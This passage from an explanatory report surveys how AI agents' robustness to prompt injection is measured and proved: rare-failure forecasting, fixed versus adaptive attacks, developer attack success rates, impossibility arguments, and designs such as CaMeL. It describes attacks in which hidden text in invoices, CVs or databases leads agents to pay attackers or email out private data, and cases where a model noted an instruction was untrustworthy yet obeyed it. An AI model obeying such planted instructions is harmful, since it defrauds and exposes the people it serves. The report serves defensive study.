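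Williams and colleagues made their tests harder to recognize by taking real conversations with an earlier model, keeping the beginning and having the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. The predicted rates of misbehavior correlated closely with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The method depends on future users resembling past ones, and it can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

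### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The best response to these limits is to learn from near misses. The $3/n$ formula treats all clean trials alike, but a model that refuses a request may have been very close to complying or nowhere near it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecasts failures in deployments much larger than the test from how close the model came to failing during testing.

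For each query in a test set, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. On suitably transformed axes this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it.

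In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, suppose the most dangerous 1% have probabilities of at least one in a million, and the worst has a probability of one in 1,000. The exponent has halved, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and the formula implies that it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | Source |
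|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 18% | Forecast |

Testers who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures. They would still learn from the forecast that a deployment with 100,000 queries is likely to include one that causes a failure about a fifth of the time.

In the main experiment, for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries to try to get instructions for making it. The researchers then forecast how Claude models would respond to the worst queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts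 were too low, which is the dangerous direction. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still be good enough. If the forecast probability of a successful attack is one in a million and the company can tolerate one in 1,000, the forecast could be far too low and the risk would still be acceptable. But Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their test sets, and they assumed that both sets of queries came from the same source. They also note that real adversaries may adapt to the model, which their simulated ones did not.

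Later researchers have found ways to estimate the probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually doesn't have.

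Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare failure from the model's answers alone. They break the path to the failure into stages and multiply the probabilities, so three stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But they generated the prompts artificially and warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

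The forecasts can go wrong on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. Their mathematical analysis shows that this can happen, for example, when the most dangerous kind of input is so rare that the test set contains none, because the line then describes only the other kinds.

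Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

To test what happens when the attacks change, they also made the forecast from the mildest family of attacks and checked it against the others. The squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from about 3 to 14. Training still helped, but it required samples of the later attacks. The company with the procurement agent could collect such samples from the malicious invoices it has already received, but it could not collect samples of an attack that nobody has invented yet.

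## What happens to a robustness score when the attacker adapts?

Most published robustness scores come from running the same fixed set of existing attacks on every system. An adaptive attacker instead studies one defense and changes the attack in response.

A fixed test set lets the designer of a defense respond to the attacks without the attacker responding in turn. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious invoices, all based on five stock phrasings. A filter that deletes those phrasings would reduce the attack success rate (the share of attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeds) to zero, but an attacker who learned of the filter would write a sixth phrasing. The designer may not have meant to game the test, but anyone who tries 20 versions of a defense and keeps the one with the best score will tend to end up with one that suits that test.

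In a pilot experiment reported in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to resist a mixture of standard attacks and new ones from an automated attacker. The average success rate of fixed attacks not seen in training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the rate for one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a new automated search for attacks succeeded in 40% of cases. The automated attacker used in training had mostly produced variations on two templates, and the model had learned to recognize those.

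### Image classifiers, 2014 to 2020

Researchers first learned from image classifiers how misleading fixed tests can be. In 2014 a team led by Christian Szegedy reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers then proposed many defenses. One of these, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of attacks on one network from about 95% to under 0.5% in its designers' 2016 tests. The next year Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it with attacks that succeeded 100% of the time.

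In 2018 Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had made damaging changes harder for standard attacks to find, but had not eliminated them. One of the two defenses they did not defeat, adversarial training, came with a much more modest claim, that the classifier got a little under half of the altered images right in a standard test. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues defeated 13 more defenses, whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

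The same thing then happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses let through more than 90% of the attacks, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

### Seven defenses under both kinds of test

He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to do office tasks, such as making payments or booking travel, while an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases. For the adaptive attacks, six programs repeatedly revised the planted text based on how the defended agent behaved.

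For each of seven published defenses, He and colleagues compared the success rates of the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average across defenses rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. The table gives the results for that model, with their own defense, RETA, in the last row.

| Defense | How it works | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
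|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after untrusted text | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | Filters incoming text | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether incoming text disrupts a secret test | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's task hidden and compares | 6.0% | 30.0% |
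| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | Retrains the model to check each action against the user's task | 3.3% | 7.5% |

Fixed attacks would have been a poor guide for choosing among these defenses, because PIGuard did far better than sandwiching under fixed attacks but far worse under adaptive ones.

Part of the average rise comes from how He and colleagues chose their cases. Adaptive attacks are expensive to run, so they used only 40 cases, all ones where a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. Even with no defense, the highest rate rose by about 11 points, but that is only a quarter more, while PIGuard's rate grew almost ninefold. The small number of cases also makes each figure imprecise. A result of 20 successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 66%.

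On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 11.5 points, to about 24%. Llama may have looked safer partly because it was less capable. It completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks when nobody attacked it, and an agent that often fails at its user's tasks may also fail at the attacker's.

### A defense trained against varied attacks

He and colleagues blame the rise on defenses that look for signs of an attack in the incoming text, which the attacker can rewrite. RETA instead trains the model to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's task, which the attacker cannot change. An automated attacker generates the training attacks and earns a higher reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones.

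Across the six adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate against RETA was 2.92% on Qwen and 3.75% on Llama, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% for the undefended models. That is a large improvement, but the average understates how often someone who tried all six attacks could succeed. On Qwen, the attacks succeeded seven times in total, and the best of them succeeded three times. Depending on how much those successes overlap, at least one attack worked on between 7.5% and 17.5% of the 40 cases. Two of the six attacks never succeeded, but with only 40 cases, their true success rates could still be as high as about 7%.

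On Qwen, the defense only slightly reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it, from 61.9% to 60.8%, though the extra reasoning made the agent slower. Under adaptive attack, the defended agent completed 55.8% of tasks, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. In some of these failures, the agent refused to use outside information that the task required.

In some other successful attacks, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. These failures matter more to anyone who wants to use a model's written reasoning as evidence of safety.

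### When an attack search fails

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (October 2026) were more cautious in their claims in *RAISED*. Their method trains a copy of a model to respond to material containing an injection the way the original model responds to the same material without the injection. On Gemma-4-12B, it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. On the larger Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most of these attacks, the attack success rate fell from 5.8% to 0.9%.

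Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, a program that improves its attacks by trial and error. Against most combinations of model and defense, its attempts never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers left the runs out of their results and limited their claims to fixed attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

The image-classifier defenses show why this caution is right. A search for attacks can fail because no attack works or because the search is poor. One way to check is to run the same search on an undefended model. In He and colleagues' tests, PISmith succeeded in 25% of cases against undefended Qwen3-4B but in only 5% against undefended Llama, where the best of the six programs succeeded in 35%. Someone who tested Llama only with PISmith might have concluded that it hardly needed a defense.

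Results for an earlier defense, SecAlign++, are another reason not to read RAISED's 1.0% as a rate for adaptive attacks. Dhouib and colleagues found that SecAlign++ did about as well as RAISED on Gemma, at 1.1%. When He and colleagues tested the same method on a different model, under the name MetaSecAlign, their best adaptive attack succeeded in 25% of cases.

### A defense that held up

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that held up under an informative adaptive test. A second language model reads whatever the agent's tools return, and the system deletes any injected instruction that model finds before the agent sees the rest. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the guard, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 54.53% to zero.

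In the adaptive test, a program wrote attack templates and refined them based on how well they worked against the defended agent. The five best templates together succeeded in 0.34% of cases against that agent. The same templates succeeded in 36.99% of cases against an agent without the defense, so the program had produced working attacks. This is better evidence for the defense than a search that finds no working attacks against either agent.

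This evidence still covers only one automated attack program and one pair of models, and it comes from the defense's designers. The program looked for templates that would work in many cases, whereas a criminal who wanted to defraud one company could spend the same effort on a single invoice. No people took part as attackers, although Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people routinely outdo automated attacks on language models. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, people produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

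An attack success rate can also be low because the agent does very little. One rival defense in Shi and colleagues' comparison restricts which tools the agent can use. It cut the success rate of fixed attacks to 0.79%, but the agent then completed only 18.8% of its tasks. An attack success rate therefore means little without the share of tasks completed.

### What the leading developers report

Developers publish their own rates in system cards, the test reports released with new models. The figures below come from cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published or updated in 2026.

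| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Operating a computer | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Using a web browser | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Using a web browser | 0.5% per attempt |
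| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% on average |

Opus 4.6's robustness depended heavily on the setting, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's card. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most scenarios when it operated a computer through the screen and the attacker could keep trying. If the procurement agent logs in to supplier websites and clicks through them, its owner can learn very little from an attack success rate measured in coding tests.

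The rise from 17.8% to 78.6% also shows that the attempts were not independent. If they had been, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts rather than 200. Some scenarios must have been much easier to attack than others, and about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts. A company that knows only the single-attempt rate cannot calculate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

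For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario. According to VentureBeat, the per-scenario rate is the share of environments in which at least one attempt worked. This rate matters more to a company whose attackers can try as often as they like. Models have clearly improved on the per-attempt rate. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not put on general sale.

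OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In a direct attack, a user tries to override the system's higher-priority instructions. The company's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of these attacks on the Sol version. Instructions hidden in emails, webpages and other material worked far more often, at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for the three versions.

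An average attack success rate like 3.77% can describe very different systems. Attacks might succeed about once in 27 attempts in every environment, in which case a persistent attacker would eventually succeed in all of them. Or they might succeed every time in one environment out of 27 and never in the rest. A deployer would need the success rate for each environment to know which case applies.

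System cards are hard to compare because the tests change. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services, and gave a score in which higher is better. Anthropic's June card reported the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding agents as 0.41% for its new model and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). In February, the rate for Opus 4.6 had been 0%. The later models were not necessarily weaker, since Anthropic may have used stronger attacks in June.

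An outside benchmark avoids some of these problems. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Such rankings help a company choose between models, but they do not show whether the best model is good enough to control payments.

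### What a credible claim has to state

Readers first need to know the threat model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, attackers who see the probabilities behind its answers, and attackers who see only the answers. A test that gives attackers more access than they would really have can make a system look weaker than it is. For example, the automated attackers used by He and colleagues could observe the agent's behavior after every attempt, whereas a dishonest supplier might see only a short reply or a payment. But the supplier may be able to rent the same model and practice on it. Anyone whose robustness claim depends on attackers being unable to do this should state that assumption and justify it.

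A robustness claim should also include how much effort the attackers made. Attacks defeated sandwiching in at most 27.5% of cases when He and colleagues tested it on Qwen, but in more than 95% when Nasr and colleagues attacked it on the same benchmark. He and colleagues limited four of their six attacks to between 80 and 260 queries per case. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, and they argue that a defense should not count as secure in the way a good cipher is if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. The two teams also used different models and cases, so effort may explain only part of the difference.

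That standard may be too strict for an agent that can do little harm. If an attack costs $10,000 to develop and would steal at most $500 from each target, nobody would develop it for a single target. But if the same attack works on more than 20 companies that use the same model and defense, the attacker could make a profit. A deployer that relies on attacks being too expensive therefore has to consider everyone the same attack would work on.

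The claim should also state the number of attempts, the number of separate tasks, and the share of those tasks in which any attempt succeeded. The total number of attempts isn't enough, because a hundred attempts could all be on one task, which shows only what persistence achieves, or be spread across a hundred tasks, which shows only how vulnerability varies across the agent's work.

Finally, readers need to know who did the testing. Shi and colleagues tested their own defense, as did He and colleagues, and most of the developers' figures come from their own tests. These results are useful, but tests by an outside team that gains from breaking the defense would be stronger evidence. Even if that team found no successful attacks, the result would need careful wording. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed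 failures does not establish reliability across settings".

For the procurement agent, a claim that met these conditions might go as follows. An outside team knew every detail of the defense, could send the agent anything a supplier could send, and saw only the responses a supplier would see. Over four weeks, the team made 200 attempts on each of 500 payment tasks and caused an unauthorized payment in two of the tasks. If the 500 tasks were typical of the agent's work, the company could say with 95% confidence that attackers like these would succeed in fewer than about 1.3% of tasks. The company would still have to argue that the criminals it expects are no more capable than the team it hired.

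## Can robustness be proved mathematically?

Even testers who know every detail of a defense can try only some of the possible attacks. A mathematical proof could cover all of them, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved such guarantees for parts of AI systems, and others have tried to prove that no complete guarantee is possible.

### Vassilev's theorem

The best-known negative result comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that applies the logic of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel showed that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. In a NIST summary, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the agency, describes the new result as showing that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt can defeat them. Guardrails here include any rules, filters or checks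 that a company uses to keep an AI system within its policy.

The main assumption of the proof in Vassilev (2025), a preprint, is that AI systems and their guardrails work by computation. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable, and a "checker" accepts a statement about those prompts if it can verify a proof of it. According to the theorem, for every checker, there is some true statement for which that checker will never accept any proof.

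There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. For any large number $n$, the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits" is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts $x$, because only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

A program could go through all the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. It would consist of some fixed instructions and the number $n$, which takes up only about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. If it output a prompt, it would have produced something that only programs of more than a million bits can produce. The program therefore never outputs anything, which means the checker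 never accepts a proof of any of these true statements.

This proof establishes less than the summary suggests. The statement that the checker cannot verify concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing that length. The search program must also be able to list the unacceptable prompts up to any given length, and a guardrail could use the same list to block them. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this requires a further argument linking the unprovable statements to failures of the filter.

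The conclusion also cannot be true of every guardrail, because a system that refuses all prompts is robust to all of them. The preprint does not require the system to remain useful. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) includes this requirement in a similar theorem about "wrappers", defenses that alter a prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can eliminate every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the prompt makes only a tiny change in the wrapper's output. Roughly, if prompts change gradually from harmless to harmful, a continuous wrapper that leaves the harmless ones alone must also leave the borderline ones almost unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover filters that reject some prompts outright, because they are not continuous.

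Every useful set of guardrails may still be vulnerable to some prompt, and the record of attacks on language models makes that plausible. But that doesn't mean such a prompt is easy to find. An attacker who tries every possible 128-bit AES key is certain to find the right one, yet AES is secure because the search would take far too long. Vassilev similarly notes that the proof gives no method for finding a successful prompt. According to NIST's summary, the goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, by constantly searching for weaknesses, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. But nobody can calculate the resources needed to get past guardrails the way cryptographers can for a cipher.

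### Why databases are easier to protect

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has a more practical reason for doubting that anyone will fully fix prompt injection. In December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

Websites use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type text that the database will run as part of the command. Engineers solved this with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. The database then treats the text only as data, so the protection covers every possible input.

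A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as a single sequence and predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter uses an AI system to score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Developers can make the attack harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to prioritize their own instructions, but these measures do not rule it out. David C therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

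This argument is about how current models work and does not prove that every model must fail. A model can learn to treat marked text differently even though it receives everything in one sequence, but it is hard to prove that it will do so for every input. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare this with memory protection in a computer chip. If the protection worked only 99% of the time, attackers would exploit the other 1%.

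It is also hard to say exactly how a model should learn to separate instructions from data. An agent that reads a supplier's guide to placing orders, for example, has to follow some of the instructions in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, lists a precise definition of this separation as an open problem, along with whether anyone can build a practical model that provably respects it. The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get around defenses that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart.

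David C advises designers to limit an AI system's actions with ordinary software, and to give a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. For example, while the procurement agent reads a supplier's quotation, it should be able to do only what the company would let that supplier do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. On this view, the deployer should presume the model is vulnerable, however well it did in tests.

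### Certified robustness for images

Researchers have proved strong guarantees for image classifiers, but only against small changes to a picture. The most widely used method is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved an exact guarantee in 2019.

The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and chooses the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each color value. Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ under this noise, and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every altered picture within a distance

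$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values.

The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the probability of any label can change. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $R$ is about 0.64 when $p_A$ is 90% and $p_B$ is 10%, and about 1.16 when they are 99% and 1%. More noise also increases $R$ for the same probabilities, but it makes the picture harder to classify.

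In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Unlike an ordinary test result, the guarantee does not depend on which inputs the attacker picks, because the defender draws the noise and the formula covers every change within the radius.

But the radius is small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at a distance of 0.5. In 2022 a team led by Nicholas Carlini raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 color values, each between 0 and 1. Within a distance of 0.5, an attacker could change every value by about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, or change a single value by half its range.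 The guarantee does not cover a sticker on a stop sign if it changes the picture by a distance of more than 0.5.

Language has no comparable measure of a small change. Adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses it, while someone can request the same payment in two completely different sentences. An attacker also does not have to make only small changes to a harmless message, since a dishonest supplier, for example, can write the whole invoice.

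Some guarantees do exist for text. In 2023 a team led by Aounon Kumar published "erase-and-check", a method that protects a filter against attackers who add distracting words to a harmful request. The method deletes words from the request and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags the original request, the method will also flag it with up to a set number of words added at the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original. But the guarantee does not hold if the attacker rewords the request. The method also becomes impractical if the added words could be anywhere, because deleting every possible combination of 20 words from a 100-word message would require about $5 \times 10^{20}$ checks.

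### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Researchers can prove more about an agent if they accept that the model may fail and restrict what the rest of the system can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs that do this. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Each design makes the agent less flexible, and most still leave the attacker some influence.

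| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Ask for an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading untrusted text | Change the content of an email the agent was going to send |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
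| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the agent reads untrusted text | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Hide instructions in other material the model reads |

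CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. It builds on the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose an employee asks the procurement agent to pay an invoice if it matches the purchase order. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model, which sees the employee's request but not the invoice, writes a short program: read the invoice, extract the amount and bank account, compare the amount with the order, and pay if they match.
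2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs to understand the invoice, the interpreter sends the text to a second model. This model can return values but cannot use any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before it runs a tool, it checks the values against the company's security policies.

Hidden text in the invoice might deceive the second model, but it cannot make the agent forward the company's emails, because the program has no step that does so. It could still make the model return the attacker's account number. The program limits which actions the agent can take but not which data it uses in them, so the company also needs a policy that the account number must come from its own vendor register.

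### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests on other models and tasks found both smaller and larger losses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, with each agent given its own CaMeL protection but no security policies set. The two benchmarks were AssetOpsBench, which consists of industrial maintenance tasks, and a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents.

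| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| Divided AgentDojo | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Divided AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected file format can open another tool, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths its program already includes. Stronger models generally lost less because they planned better, although Fable 5 shows the pattern is unreliable.

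Security policies can reduce task completion more than the planning restriction does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks using GPT-5.2. It completed 67% of them with the policy checks off and 37.5% with the checks on. In a separate run on all of AgentDojo, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. A company would have to measure this loss on its own work, since these results vary too much to predict it.

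### What gets past CaMeL

Attacks are hardest to stop when the user's task is to follow instructions in a document. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill it describes. If an attacker replaces the file with a different bill, the agent pays the attacker by doing exactly what the user asked. CaMeL's threat model excludes this attack. It is the central problem for a procurement agent, because every invoice is a request for money from someone outside the company.

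A flexible plan can also undo the protection. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL ran with the policies off and was asked to follow a file's instructions, it sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The attacker could then choose any tool by writing its name in the file.

CaMeL's tracking has gaps too. Suppose a program labels a customer "rich" by default and changes the label only if the bank balance is low. CaMeL marks a label as secret when the program changes it because of secret data. If the balance is high, the label doesn't change, so CaMeL still treats it as public, and an email sent only to customers labeled "rich" would reveal something about the balance. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks secrets. Each failure can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated failures can reveal all of it.

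Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. They had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept the hidden text away from their planning models. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the data to the outsider.

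Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests of five models on 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence than the argument from the design. That argument depends on the interpreter keeping the two channels apart, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter inherits some of CaMeL's tracking gaps.

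Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a further weakness, because they must act on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. In its tests, an attack that altered pixels got past even the strongest extra check, in which two models compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure. An advertiser could use such an attack to steer an agent to its own products. The extra checks also made the agent process 6.57 times as much text as an undefended one.

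### Proofs checked by computer

In 2026 researchers began to prove such guarantees with software that checks every step of the mathematics. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and everything computed from it inherits the label. They used Lean, one such proof checker, to prove a property called noninterference for every program in the language. This means that changing a secret cannot affect what an outsider sees, except possibly through whether the program finishes. Changing untrusted text likewise cannot affect the actions that the labels protect, with the same possible exception. The guarantee covers programs that a language model writes, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

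The guarantee allows one kind of exception, in which a program "endorses" an untrusted value and treats it as trusted from then on. The agent needs endorsement to pay a bill from a file. With the protections on and endorsement allowed, it completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times by replacing a bill that the agent was supposed to pay. Disallowing endorsement blocked that attack but lowered another model's completion rate from 75% to 62.5%.

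Only about a third of the combinations of task and attack seriously tested the labels. In the rest, the attacker needed an action that would not normally appear in the agent's program, so planning in advance was usually enough to stop the attack.

Noninterference is too strict for some agents, such as a calendar assistant that has to reveal private information to tell people when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart by injecting instructions into it, the attacker could also tell them apart by sending ordinary input to the imaginary agent. This definition allows an injection to reveal free times, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed them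 too, but it doesn't allow one to reveal a password.

Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove that an agent meets this standard if every tool that an injection could use is permanently removed before any untrusted text reaches the model. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction makes one tool call and that secrets do not affect when the model disobeys. It holds however the attacker words the injection. However, an agent that loses its email tool cannot reply to the message it has just read.

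Human approval can restore some of that ability, depending on what the employee approves. If the employee approves only the use of the email tool and the agent can then fill in the message, an injection can use that approval to send private data. If the employee approves the exact message, the agent can send nothing else. Dongol shows that even then, an attacker who can see when the message arrives may learn whether a secret matches it.

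The standard covers leaks but not unwanted actions that reveal nothing, such as a forged payment from the procurement agent. An agent that refuses every action also meets the standard, so, as Dongol notes, anyone using the standard must check separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### Which claims about an agent can be proved

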